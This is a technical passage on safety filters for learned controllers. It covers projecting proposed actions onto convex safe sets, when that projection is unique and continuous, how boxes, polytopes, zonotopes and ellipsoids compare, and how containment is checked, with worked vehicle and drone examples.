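Convexity guarantees a single nearest safe action only for some measures of distance. Suppose the size of a change is its largest component in absolute value, so a change of (0.6, −0.2) has size 0.6. If the safe set is u₁ ≤ 0.4, which is convex, and the proposed action is (1, 0), the first component must change by at least 0.6. The second component can also change by up to 0.6 without increasing the size of the change, so all actions (0.4, y) with y between −0.6 and 0.6 are tied for nearest.

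These ties occur for every proposal in the square with u₁ > 0.4. Each such proposal has an interval of nearest actions, and the solver determines which one the machine carries out. An engineer might still choose this distance because it gives a linear programme when the safe set is a polytope. Adding a small penalty on the squared straight-line distance makes the answer unique again.

The uniqueness proof fails for the largest-component distance because of the shape formed by the points at a fixed distance d from u. For straight-line distance, these points form a circle or sphere, which contains no straight segment, so the midpoint of any two of them lies inside, closer to u. For the largest-component distance, they form a square, and two points on the same side have a midpoint on that side, which is no closer to u. *Non-uniformly continuous nearest point maps* states the general condition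 that if the distance is strictly convex, meaning that its spheres contain no segments, a closed convex set never has two points nearest to the same proposal.

Weighted versions of straight-line distance meet this condition and are useful when a change in one component matters more than the same change in another, such as when passengers mind swerving more than braking. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) proves that projection onto a closed convex set remains unique and non-expansive under any such weighting, as long as one measures the outputs with the same weights.

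The weights affect which action the projection returns. Suppose the convex set consists of the allowed actions on or to the left of the left tangent line. With equal weights, the proposal (1, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.433). If sideways changes count double, it becomes about (0.43, 0.25), so the vehicle swerves less and slows down more. Projection with these weights can increase the ordinary distance between two proposals by a factor of up to 1.25.

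### When the state changes

The discussion so far covers a single state. The safe action set changes as the machine moves, and the safeguard's output can jump even if the set is convex in every state and the proposed action stays the same.

Mestres and colleagues give a small example. The state x and the action u are single numbers, an action is safe if xu ≤ 0, and the policy always proposes 2. If x is negative or zero, 2 is safe and stays unchanged. If x is positive, only actions up to 0 are safe, so the projection changes 2 to 0. The safe set is convex and the nearest safe action is unique in every state, but the output still jumps from 2 to 0 as x rises above zero.

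A theorem of the mathematician Claude Berge gives conditions that rule out such jumps. If the proposal and the safe action set both change continuously with the state, and the set is closed, bounded and non-empty, then a unique nearest action also changes continuously. For the set to change continuously, a small change of state must not add or remove actions abruptly. The example violates this condition because all actions above 0 disappear at once.

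Engineers often check a simpler condition on the constraints, called Slater's condition, which requires an action that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. *Exponential Stability of Parametric Optimization-Based Controllers via Lur'e Contractivity* (2024) quotes a result that covers projection. If the constraints are smooth and convex in the action, the proposal varies smoothly with the state, and Slater's condition holds in a state, then the output is continuous at and around that state. In the small example, the condition fails at x = 0, where xu is zero whatever the action. For linear constraints, Mestres and colleagues describe a linear programme that tests Slater's condition without first computing the safeguard's output.

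The condition is sufficient for continuity but not necessary. When the car is exactly its stopping distance from the wall, full braking is the only safe action, which leaves no margin. But the range of safe pedal positions shrinks gradually to that one action as the car approaches that distance, so the output stays continuous.

Without Slater's condition, the output can even grow without bound. In another example from Mestres and colleagues, the safeguard chooses the safe action nearest to zero. That action is 0 in state (1, 0), but about −100 in state (1, 0.1) and about −10,000 in state (1, 0.01). A real machine has limits, so near (1, 0) it would have no allowed action that meets the safety condition. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) finds that barrier-function filters that choose the smallest safe command are continuous in the interior of the safe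 state set. It also finds that the function α does not affect where jumps can occur, so making α looser or stricter can't remove a possible jump on the boundary.

A safeguard that checks the next state at every time step stays safe despite such jumps, because each output still comes from the safe action set. In continuous time, continuity alone may not be enough. Proofs usually require the output to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each state it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. A well-known counterexample by Robinson, which Mestres and colleagues analyse, satisfies Slater's condition everywhere but fails this requirement. It has two state components, four action components and four linear constraints. Between the states (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0.00005), one component of the output changes by 0.005, which is a hundred times the change in the state. This ratio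 grows without limit closer to the origin.

If that component drives the second part of the state while the first part grows at a constant rate, two different motions can start from the origin under the same safeguard. The standard invariance proof assumes a unique motion, so it doesn't apply here. A stricter condition on the constraints restores the Lipschitz property, such as requiring the gradients of all constraints that hold with equality at the output to be linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). With a single action component and linear constraints, Slater's condition is enough.

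Choosing a new convex set in each state can create a jump where the true safe action set has none. Suppose the engineer always uses the actions on the outer side of one of the two tangent lines, picking the line that requires the smaller change to the proposed action, and the policy keeps proposing (1, 0). The vehicle gets the left set if it starts 0.01 to the left of its original position and the right set if it starts 0.01 to the right, and the two outputs are about 0.85 apart. Because each set is convex, slightly different proposals in one state no longer send the vehicle to opposite sides, but a slight difference in position does send it to opposite sides.

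A continuous rule for choosing safe actions may exist even when projection jumps. Michael's selection theorem guarantees one if the safe action set is closed, convex and non-empty in every state, and no safe action disappears abruptly under a small change of state. *Continuous selections of multivalued mappings* (2014) surveys research on this and related theorems. But that rule need not follow the policy's proposals. Suppose the safe actions are the numbers from 0 to 1 in every state except one, where only 0 is safe. The theorem applies, and always choosing 0 is a continuous safe rule. But if the policy always proposes 1, projection gives 1 in every state except that one, where it gives 0.

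## Choosing between boxes, polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids

Every closed convex set has a single action nearest to each proposal, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one convex set over another. Boxes, polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids are common choices, and they differ in how much of the true safe action set they can cover and how much computation they need. A box limits each component of the action separately, while a polytope can have flat faces in any direction. A zonotope is a polytope formed by sweeping a centre point back and forth along each of a series of vectors in turn, called its generators.

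### Formulas and operations

A safeguard must test whether an action lies in the safe set and project actions onto it. Computing the set takes further operations. A linear map multiplies every point of a set by a matrix. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point obtained by adding a point from one to a point from the other. The intersection of two sets contains the points they share, and engineers need it to combine a safety condition with the machine's limits.

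*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) compares these shapes and several others. The last three rows of the table follow that comparison, for sets in n dimensions.

| | Box | Polytope | Zonotope | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | a ≤ u ≤ b | Lu ≤ l | u = c + Gβ, every βᵢ between −1 and 1 | (u − c)ᵀQ(u − c) ≤ 1 |
| Numbers to store | 2n | m(n + 1) for m faces | n(p + 1) for p generators | n(n + 3)/2 |
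| Membership test | compare each component with its limits | check m inequalities | solve a linear programme for β | evaluate the formula |
| Projection | clip each component | quadratic programme | quadratic programme with extra variables β | search for one number |
| Linear map | usually not a box | a polytope, but at exponential cost unless M is invertible | multiply c and G by M | an ellipsoid, by matrix products |
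| Minkowski sum | add the limits | a polytope, but at exponential cost | add the centres, list all generators | usually not an ellipsoid |
| Intersection | keep the tighter limits | list all inequalities | usually not a zonotope | usually not an ellipsoid |

With six action components, a box always takes 12 numbers to describe and an ellipsoid takes 27. The engineer can make a polytope or zonotope fit better by adding faces or generators, but each addition requires more numbers.

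### Projecting an action onto each shape

Clipping replaces any component outside its limits with the nearest limit. In the box −1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 0.4, −1 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1, which keeps the vehicle short of the disc, clipping changes the proposal (1, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.7). The result is the nearest action in the box because the squared distance is a sum with one term per component, and clipping minimizes each term separately.

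For a polytope, the faces interact. Take the allowed actions on or to the left of the left tangent line:

−1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1, u₁ − √3u₂ ≤ 0

Suppose the policy proposes (−1, −1), full speed backwards and to the right. This is harmless, since the obstacle is in front, but it breaks the last inequality. Projecting onto the tangent line alone gives (−1.18, −0.68), which exceeds the machine's limit. Clipping that to (−1, −0.68) breaks the last inequality again. The nearest allowed action is (−1, −1/√3) ≈ (−1, −0.577), where the two faces meet.

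To check this, compare the vector from the result to the proposal with the vectors that point straight out of the two faces:

(0, −0.423) = 0.244 · (1, −√3) + 0.244 · (−1, 0)

Both weights are positive, so (−1, −0.577) meets the 90-degree condition for a nearest action. If a weight were negative, the nearest action would lie off that face. A quadratic programming solver automates this search for the faces that contain the nearest action.

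For a zonotope, the solver minimises ½‖c + Gβ − u‖² over β, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1. This problem has p unknowns instead of n. Several values of β may describe the same action, but the nearest action is still unique.

For an ellipsoid, one unknown is enough, whatever the number of components. The largest ellipse inside the box above is

(u₁ + 0.3)²/0.49 + u₂² ≤ 1

Suppose the policy proposes (1, 1), which is (1.3, 1) as measured from the ellipse's centre. At the nearest point, the direction to the proposal is perpendicular to the ellipse. This condition puts the nearest point, again measured from the centre, at

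(0.637/(0.49 + μ), 1/(1 + μ))

for some μ > 0. At μ = 0 the formula gives the proposal, and as μ grows the point moves inward. It reaches the ellipse when

0.8281/(0.49 + μ)² + 1/(1 + μ)² = 1

The left side falls as μ rises, so there is only one positive solution. Newton's method, started at 0, gives 0.214, 0.445, 0.603, 0.650 and 0.653, where it settles. The safe action is (0.257, 0.605). Clipping to the box would have given (0.4, 1), leaving the sideways component unchanged, whereas projecting onto the ellipse reduces both.

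*Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal Control Problem* (2025) calls this kind of condition the secular equation and also solves it with Newton's method. If the ellipsoid's axes are not aligned with the components, a rotation is needed first. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) recommends preparing the ellipsoid's matrix once when projecting many points. A safeguard whose ellipsoid changes shape with the state must repeat this preparation at each step.

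### Maps and sums in reachability computations

To find out which actions are safe, engineers often compute the set of states that the machine could reach. If the state lies in a set X, the action in V and the disturbance in W, a linear system's possible next states are

AX ⊕ BV ⊕ W

where ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum. Each further time step needs another linear map and another sum. With zonotopes, both are exact and amount to a few matrix products and a longer list of generators. This is the main reason why zonotopes are common in such computations.

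Boxes are easy to add, but a rotated box generally has to be enclosed in a larger one. If the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest box around the rotated square has twice its area. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and according to *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), one often has to split boxes to limit it. In a safeguard, the oversized prediction makes the safeguard more conservative. Ellipsoids can be rotated without error, but each sum has to be enclosed in a new ellipsoid.

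Polytopes stay exact, but computing with them can become prohibitively slow. Sigl and Althoff (2023), in *M-Representation of Polytopes*, note that the time needed to compute a Minkowski sum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, whether the polytopes are described by their faces or their corners. Linear maps are trivial to apply using corners, but using faces, a map without an inverse also takes exponential time. Such maps are common in control. For example, a drone with two thrusts and six state variables has a matrix B with six rows and two columns, so B has no inverse. Sigl and Althoff propose another description that makes linear maps, Minkowski sums and convex hulls fast to compute, although recovering the corners from it can again take exponential time.

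A drawback of zonotopes is that every sum adds generators. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) describes this as critical when a computation applies the sum repeatedly. Althoff and colleagues explain that if each step adds the same number of generators, the memory and time for a whole prediction grow with the square of the number of steps. Replacing the zonotope with a simpler, larger one after each step makes the growth linear but brings back the wrapping effect. For linear systems that don't change over time, they describe a rearranged computation that keeps the growth linear without the extra conservatism.

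An engineer doesn't have to use one shape throughout. In the formula for the safe actions of a control-affine system, the safe state set was a polytope with rows Lᵢ, and the list m contained the largest value that each Lᵢw can take. If the disturbance set is a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, g₂ and so on, Walter and colleagues give a formula that yields this value without any optimisation:

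mᵢ = Lᵢc + |Lᵢg₁| + |Lᵢg₂| + …

The result is a polytope of safe actions, ready for projection, and the expensive polytope sum never comes up.

Constrained zonotopes, another compromise, add linear equations on β to the zonotope formula, which lets them represent any polytope. Their linear maps, sums and intersections can be computed exactly, but projecting onto one still requires solving a quadratic programme. In *Integration of Prior Knowledge into Direct Learning for Safe Control*, Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025) design controllers for safe sets that are constrained zonotopes or ordinary polytopes. They use linear programmes to check whether all possible next states stay inside the set.

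### How much each shape leaves out

The set to the left of the tangent line is a polytope with an area of 2, so a polytope can cover all of it. The largest zonotope inside it covers 72 percent. This is a hexagon centred near (−0.09, 0.47), with generators of about (0.46, 0), (0, 0.26) and (0.46, 0.26). It can't cover more because a zonotope looks the same after a half-turn about its centre and the set does not. The largest ellipse covers 65 percent and the largest box 54 percent.

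Which actions a set contains matters as well as its area. The largest ellipse and the largest box both exclude (0, 0), the action that stops the vehicle. If the box must contain (0, 0), it can't allow any forward motion, because a box that contains (0, 0) and an action with a positive u₁ also contains (u₁, 0), which is on the wrong side of the tangent line. The hexagon contains (0, 0) and still allows the vehicle to move forwards.

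Boxes do worst when the components of an action depend on each other. Let a₁ and a₂ be the thrusts of a drone's two rotors, measured relative to their values at hover. The sum of the thrusts makes the drone climb and the difference makes it rotate. Suppose the sum can range from −2 to 2 but the difference must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The safe set is then a long diagonal strip, which a zonotope with the generators (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1) describes exactly. The largest box inside it limits each thrust to between −0.1 and 0.1, so it covers 5 percent of the strip and allows a tenth of the climbing thrust.

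In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) used optimisation to compute a new set of safe actions in each state of a simulated two-rotor drone. This worked with zonotopes, which covered 28 percent of the action space on average. When they used boxes instead, the optimisation problem often had no solution, which they attribute to the poor fit between a box and the largest set of safe actions. The result is from one system, and it depends on how they posed the problem as well as on the shape. A box of zero width around a single safe action would always fit, though it would leave the policy with only that action.

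The misfit between round and square shapes grows quickly with the number of components:

| Components | Share of a cube that the ball inside it fills | Share of a ball that the largest cube inside it fills | Fewest faces for a 90 percent fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 64% | 7 |
| 6 | 8% | 5.7% | about 350 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.4% | about 12,500 |

The last column gives a lower bound on the number of faces a polytope needs if it lies inside a ball and reaches at least 90 percent of the way from the centre to the surface in every direction. Each flat face can cover only a small cap of the sphere, and covering the whole sphere takes far more caps in higher dimensions. Polytopes can approximate any bounded convex set arbitrarily closely, but a curved set in many dimensions may need an impractical number of faces.

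These volumes overstate some losses and don't show others. A ball inside a ten-dimensional cube reaches the middle of every face, so any one motor can run at full power while the others are idle. But the ball excludes the cube's corners, which are 3.2 times as far from the centre as the middles of the faces. When all ten motors run equally, each is limited to 32 percent of full power. A cube inside a ball limits each motor to 32 percent of the ball's radius, even when the other nine are idle. Which loss matters more depends on the task.

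Ball-shaped limits occur in practice, for example when total motor power is limited. Stolz and colleagues also simulated a two-legged walker with six action components and such a limit, and more than 92 percent of the cube of actions exceeded it. They approximated the ball from inside with a zonotope of 36 generators. Storing the zonotope takes 222 numbers, while the same shape described as a general polytope could have up to 753,984 faces.

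Ellipsoidal action sets can also follow directly from the safety condition. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) steer a simulated drone through a maze covered with overlapping ellipsoids of safe positions and velocities. The next state is affine in the acceleration, so the accelerations that satisfy the discrete-time barrier condition form an exact ellipse. The approximation is in the safe state set, because ellipsoids don't fill the corners of a corridor. Even after training on the full dataset, the safeguard corrected about two fifths of the proposed actions, though they caution that a correction doesn't necessarily mean a collision was imminent.

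A result that goes back to Fritz John's 1948 theorem limits how poorly the largest ellipsoid inside a convex set can fit it. Every bounded closed convex set with an interior contains exactly one ellipsoid of largest volume. Enlarging this ellipsoid about its centre by a factor of n, the number of dimensions, always covers the set. For centrally symmetric sets, such as boxes and zonotopes, a factor of √n is enough.

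John's theorem guarantees that the largest-volume ellipsoid inside a bounded convex set in n dimensions will contain the whole set if enlarged about its centre by a factor of n, or √n if the set is symmetric about a point. No smaller factors work in general. The largest ellipse in a triangle needs a factor of 2, and the largest one in a square needs √2. In ten dimensions, the ellipsoid may therefore reach only a tenth of the way from its centre to the edge of the set in some direction, or about a third of the way in the symmetric case.

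### Fast projection solvers

A standard solver can usually project onto a polytope quickly enough when the action has only a few components. Speed matters more when training needs millions of projections, or when the safety method produces a polytope with many faces. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) predict how a backup controller would bring the machine to safety and check the prediction at a series of moments. Each moment adds a linear inequality on the current action. A longer prediction enlarges the safe state set, but the extra inequalities slow the projection.

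*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) speeds up projection by splitting it into two easy parts. For a polytope, it adds a variable for the left side of each inequality, which turns the constraints into a set of linear equations and a box. Projecting onto the equations takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box is done by clipping. The algorithm alternates between the two projections and keeps a running correction so that it converges to the nearest point in the polytope. A graphics processor can do this for many proposals at once. The method also works for some curved sets, but they must be convex.

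The learned method Πnet was tested on problems with 100 and 1,000 variables, far more than most action sets have. It solved the vast majority of the non-convex problems. A solution counted as correct if it broke no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5 percent of the optimum. DC3, another learned method, was slightly faster, but its constraint violations on the large problems were too big for practical use. On those problems, training a network with a general-purpose solver as its last layer took about 14 hours, while training Πnet took a small fraction of that.

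When Πnet stops after a fixed number of rounds, its output satisfies the equations exactly but may slightly violate an inequality. Even a violation of 0.001 matters for a safeguard. An engineer can allow for this by moving every face of the set inward by a proven bound on the error, which makes the safeguard slightly more conservative.

The exact projection of an unsafe proposal lies on the boundary of the safe set, so an approximation can be arbitrarily close to it and still be outside the set. Findeisen and colleagues avoid this problem for ellipsoids by starting at the centre and taking a fixed number of steps toward the projection. A penalty that grows near the boundary and a limit on the step length keep every intermediate point inside, so the computation can stop after any step and return a safe action. The policy and this safeguard together take up about 36 kibibytes of permanent memory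 on a small microcontroller.

The fixed-step method is less accurate than exact projection. For the ellipse and the proposal (1, 1) from the worked example, ten steps with the longest permitted step lengths give about (0.28, 0.50), which is 0.10 from the exact projection. The error bound of Findeisen and colleagues guarantees only that this distance is below 0.63. The bound shrinks more slowly for elongated ellipsoids and for proposals far outside them. In this example, scaling the proposal toward the centre until it reaches the ellipse changes it by 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the ten steps and 0.84 for the exact projection. With an ellipsoid of this size, the Newton search reaches the exact answer in five steps, so the fixed-step method is most useful when a safe output and a fixed computing time matter more than the smallest possible correction.

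## Computing a convex set that contains only safe actions

After choosing a shape, the engineer usually leaves some of its parameters free, such as its centre and size, and then chooses values that make the set as large as possible while keeping it inside the safe action set. Because this optimisation may have relied on approximations or rounded numbers, the engineer next proves that the resulting set is inside the safe action set. Finally, the engineer checks that the resulting set contains at least one action in every state the system can reach.

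### Two safe half-planes

For the vehicle facing the disc, we can prove by hand that a convex set of actions is safe if it contains (0, 0) and no point inside the disc. Under any action u in the set, the vehicle moves along the segment from (0, 0) to u. Both ends of the segment are in the set, so by convexity the whole segment is too, and the vehicle never enters the disc.

The front set consists of the actions in the square with u₁ ≤ 0.4. It contains (0, 0), and it is safe because every point inside the disc has u₁ above 0.4.

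The side set consists of the actions in the square with u₂ ≥ u₁/√3, or about 0.577u₁. Its edge is the left tangent line, which passes through (0, 0). The disc's centre is on the other side of this line, 0.8 sin 30° = 0.4 away. This distance equals the disc's radius, so the disc touches the line without crossing it, and the side set is safe too.

Neither set can be empty, because both allow the vehicle to stop. The same holds after the vehicle moves. From any position outside the disc, the engineer can draw a tangent line that separates the vehicle from the disc, and stopping is again allowed.

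The condition about (0, 0) is necessary. The half-plane u₂ ≥ 0.4 also has no point inside the disc, but it contains (1, 0.5), and the path to that point passes through the obstacle.

### The largest ellipsoid in a polytope

Suppose the safe actions form a polytope, as they do for control-affine systems with flat-sided limits, and the engineer wants the largest ellipsoid inside it. Write the ellipsoid as all points c + Bz with ‖z‖ ≤ 1, where c is the centre and B is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. For a face a·u ≤ b, the largest value of a·u over the ellipsoid is a·c + ‖Ba‖, which occurs when z points along Ba. The ellipsoid is therefore inside the polytope exactly when

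a·c + ‖Ba‖ ≤ b for every face

The volume is proportional to the determinant of B. The logarithm of this determinant is concave in B, and the constraints are convex in c and B, so maximising log det B is a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

For the front set, the solution can be found by hand. The faces u₁ ≤ 0.4 and −u₁ ≤ 1 require c₁ + ‖Be₁‖ ≤ 0.4 and −c₁ + ‖Be₁‖ ≤ 1, where e₁ = (1, 0). Adding these gives ‖Be₁‖ ≤ 0.7, and the other two faces likewise give ‖Be₂‖ ≤ 1. These norms are the lengths of the columns of B, and a determinant is at most the product of its column lengths, so det B ≤ 0.7. The ellipse centred at (−0.3, 0) with half-axes 0.7 and 1 reaches this bound, so it is the solution.

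The face-by-face check works for other inner shapes as well. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, note that it takes polynomial time whenever the outer set is a polytope described by inequalities. The difficulty of a containment check depends mostly on how the engineer describes the two sets. *pycvxset* (2024), a software package for convex sets, implements the checks in the first three rows of this table exactly:

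| Inner set | Outer set | Exact check |
|---|---|---|
| box, polytope, zonotope or ellipsoid | polytope described by its faces | one maximisation per face |
| polytope described by its corners | any of these shapes | test every corner |
| ellipsoid | ellipsoid | one semidefinite programme |
| zonotope | zonotope | co-NP-complete |
| polytope described by its faces | polytope described by its corners | co-NP-complete |

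A semidefinite programme is a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. A "no" answer to a co-NP-complete problem has a short proof. Here, that proof is a single point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set. No known algorithm solves every case of a co-NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most experts think none exists.

### A linear test for one zonotope inside another

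The zonotope row matters in practice because reachability computations produce zonotopes, and the safe state set is often a zonotope too. The engineer then has to check whether all possible next states, a zonotope with centre c₁ and generator matrix G₁, lie in a safe zonotope with centre c₂ and generator matrix G₂. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give a test that needs only a linear programme. It looks for a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

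G₁ = G₂Γ and c₂ − c₁ = G₂γ

such that in each row, the absolute values of the entries of Γ and γ add up to at most 1.

If such a Γ and γ exist, the inner zonotope is contained in the outer one. Any point of the inner zonotope has the form c₁ + G₁β, with every component of β between −1 and 1. Substituting the two equations gives

c₁ + G₁β = c₂ + G₂(Γβ − γ)

The condition on the rows implies that every component of Γβ − γ is also between −1 and 1, so the point belongs to the outer zonotope.

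Take the two-rotor drone whose safe thrusts form a diagonal strip with generators (1, 1) and (0.1, −0.1). To test the box that limits each thrust to between −0.1 and 0.1, write the box's generators in terms of the strip's:

(0.1, 0) = 0.05 · (1, 1) + 0.5 · (0.1, −0.1)

(0, 0.1) = 0.05 · (1, 1) − 0.5 · (0.1, −0.1)

The row sums are 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The box passes, but no larger box of this form would, because the second row sum is exactly 1.

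The inner zonotope can fail the test even when it lies inside the outer one. The test requires one linear rule, Γβ − γ, that turns the coefficients of every inner point into valid outer coefficients, whereas containment only requires that each inner point have some valid outer coefficients. Sadraddini and Tedrake found a three-dimensional example in which a zonotope with three generators lies inside one with five, but the inner one passes the test only after it is shrunk to 99.15 percent of its size.

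They also measured how conservative the test is on more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, each with at most 12 generators. To pass the test, the inner zonotope had to shrink less than 1 percent more than an exact test would require in nearly 98 percent of cases, and never more than 10 percent more. They expect the test to be more conservative in higher dimensions, but they could not check this because the exact answer requires listing the corners.

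Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove that the test requires at most √m times the necessary shrinkage when the inner zonotope has m generators and the same centre as the outer one. If the centres differ, the offset counts as one more generator. With 30 generators this factor is 5.5, far worse than in any of the random trials. They also prove that the test is exact when the outer zonotope's generators are linearly independent and equal in number to its dimensions, as in the drone example.

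Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, give exact algorithms that run in polynomial time if the dimension, or the number of generators of either zonotope, is fixed. Eisenbrand and colleagues have a randomised algorithm whose worst-case error depends on the dimension rather than the number of generators. It can wrongly report containment with a small probability that the user chooses, so a safeguard built on it would carry the same risk.

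### Zonotopes with adjustable generators

Walter and colleagues use the linear test to compute a zonotope of safe actions. They draw the generator directions at random and keep them fixed, so only the centre and the generator lengths l₁, l₂, … remain free. They then maximise the product of the lengths, requiring that the zonotope stay within the machine's limits and that the set of next states for all its actions pass the test against the safe state set. With linearised dynamics, this is a convex problem.

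The optimisation uses the product of the lengths in place of the volume because the volume is harder to compute. The generators' directions are fixed, so the two are proportional when there are as many generators as dimensions. Walter and colleagues warn that with more generators this no longer holds, and the product favours round zonotopes over elongated ones, even where the true safe action set is elongated. For example, with three generators in the plane, 60 degrees apart, lengths of 1, 1 and 1 give a product of 1 and an area of 10.4, while lengths of 3, 1 and 0.25 give a product of 0.75 and an area of 13.9. If both zonotopes fit, the optimisation ranks the first higher, although its area is smaller.

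The product is also zero if any length is zero, so the optimisation cannot drop a useless generator. The front set is a rectangle, and two generators along the axes cover all of it. Adding a diagonal generator reduces the coverage to 90 percent, because the optimisation gives it a length of 0.38 and has to shorten the other two to make room. Walter and colleagues recommend keeping the number of generators close to the number of action components.

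In *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff (2024) fit zonotopes to sets of states using an objective based on the exact volume formula. In n dimensions, this formula has one term for every choice of n generators. They replace the product of lengths in each term with its nth root to make the objective concave. With 100 generators in 20 dimensions, the formula would have about 5 × 10²⁰ terms, so for larger systems they maximise the volume of a simpler zonotope inside the main one, using at most 1,500 terms.

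### Projecting without constructing the set

If the safeguard only needs the nearest safe action, the engineer can skip the action set altogether. Walter and colleagues replace the requirement that the action lie in a given set with the requirement that the next states lie in the safe state set. Suppose an action v leads to the states Mv + c plus noise from a zonotope centred at zero with generators W, and the safe state set is a zonotope with centre s and generators G. The projection then becomes

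minimise ½‖v − u‖² over v, Γ and γ

subject to W = GΓ, s − c − Mv = Gγ, and row sums of at most 1

together with the machine's limits on v. The action v appears only linearly in the constraints, so this is a quadratic programme. Its solution contains the safe action and, in Γ and γ, the proof that the action is safe.

The allowed actions still form a convex set, even without an explicit description of it. If two actions satisfy the constraints, each with its own Γ and γ, then any weighted average of the actions also satisfies them, with Γ and γ averaged using the same weights. The nearest allowed action is therefore still unique.

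Computing the set requires solving a larger optimisation problem at every time step. For a drone with two thrusts, six state variables, 30 generators for the safe state set and six for the noise, the problem has 212 unknowns instead of two. Markgraf and colleagues distinguish safeguards that work directly with the safety constraints, such as projection, from those that need the set's centre or boundary points, for example to pull actions toward the interior. Walter and colleagues compute their zonotope for a safeguard of the second type.

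### Growing regions between obstacles

With many obstacles, the engineer first has to decide which side of each one to stay on. Robin Deits and Russ Tedrake's algorithm IRIS determines these sides while growing a convex region from a seed point. *STAR-Filter* (2026) describes IRIS's output as a polytope of maximum volume among convex obstacles, but IRIS finds only a local maximum, which depends on the seed.

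IRIS starts with a small ellipsoid around the seed and alternates between two steps. The first step finds the point on each obstacle that the ellipsoid would touch first if it were inflated, and places a plane there that separates the obstacle from the ellipsoid. These planes bound a polytope. The second step uses log-determinant maximisation to find the largest ellipsoid inside that polytope. IRIS repeats both steps with the new ellipsoid until the volume hardly grows.

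In the vehicle example, a small circle around (0, 0) first touches the disc at (0.4, 0). The separating line is u₁ = 0.4, which gives the front set. The largest ellipse in the front set touches the disc at the same point, so the next round gives the same line and the algorithm stops without finding the side set from this seed.

For a robot arm, the region has to be a set of joint angles, and obstacles have complicated shapes in that space. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (2025) reviews the available methods. One family uses polynomial optimisation to produce regions that are provably free of collisions. The newer IRIS variants, IRIS-NP, IRIS-NP2 and IRIS-ZO, are much faster, but their regions are only probabilistically free of collisions. IRIS-ZO samples joint angles in the current region, finds collisions and cuts them off with planes.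 It runs well on graphics processors because it needs little more than collision checks.

This speed also comes with smaller regions. *GCS-Bridging* (2026) compared four versions on a two-armed robot and found that IRIS-ZO and its GPU version produced relatively small regions. Because these overlapped poorly, the planner needed more of them and found paths with worse objective values.

A planner can recheck its finished path for collisions before the robot moves. A safeguard has no second check, so a probabilistic region must be proven safe before the safeguard can use it. The region must also contain the robot's current position. Otherwise, the robot may have to pass through an obstacle to reach the region, as with the half-plane u₂ ≥ 0.4.

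### Sets described by polynomials

Nonlinear dynamics can give the safe action set curved edges, as in the example from Kochdumper and colleagues. Didier Henrion and Christophe Louembet proposed an algorithm that finds a convex subset of a set described by polynomial inequalities. It searches the boundary for the point where the set bends inward most sharply, adds the tangent plane there as a new constraint, and repeats until no inward bend remains. The algorithm leaves a convex set unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee the largest possible convex subset of a nonconvex set.

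For the vehicle, the polynomial inequality

(u₁ − 0.8)² + u₂² − 0.16 ≥ 0

describes the end points outside the disc. A circle bends equally everywhere, so nothing favours one cut over another. A cut at (0.4, 0) gives the front set, and one at (0.6, 0.346) gives the side set. A cut at the top of the disc, (0.8, 0.4), gives u₂ ≥ 0.4, which is unsafe because the polynomial says nothing about the path.

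Polynomials also allow a compact kind of proof. For the front set, let s = 0.4 − u₁, which is never negative there. Then

(u₁ − 0.8)² + u₂² − 0.16 = s² + u₂² + 0.8s

Every term on the right is at least zero, so no action in the front set ends inside the disc. Such a decomposition is called a sum-of-squares certificate, and a computer can search for one by solving a semidefinite programme. The programme grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomials, which Schäfer and colleagues cite as a drawback of computing barrier functions this way.

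### The invariance trap

An engineer may replace the safe action set with any non-empty subset of it, because every action in the subset still leads to a safe state. Replacing the safe state set with a subset is riskier, even if the subset is convex and all its states are safe.

Suppose an object has position p and velocity v, and must stay within |p| ≤ 5. At the next step its position is p + v and its velocity is v + u, where the action u satisfies |u| ≤ 1. The box |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 looks like a cautious choice of safe state set. From any state in it, the action u = −v stops the object at a position between −2 and 2, where it can stay indefinitely. The box is therefore part of the largest control invariant set.

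But the box is not control invariant. From (1, 1), the next position is 2 whatever the action, so every action leaves the box. A safeguard that requires the next state to be in the box finds no safe action from (1, 1), although u = −1 would be safe. The same happens wherever |p + v| > 1, which is a quarter of the box.

Removing those states leaves the hexagon

|p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, |p + v| ≤ 1

From any state (p, v) in the hexagon, the action u = −v leads to (p + v, 0), which is also in the hexagon. This makes the hexagon control invariant, so a safeguard can use it.

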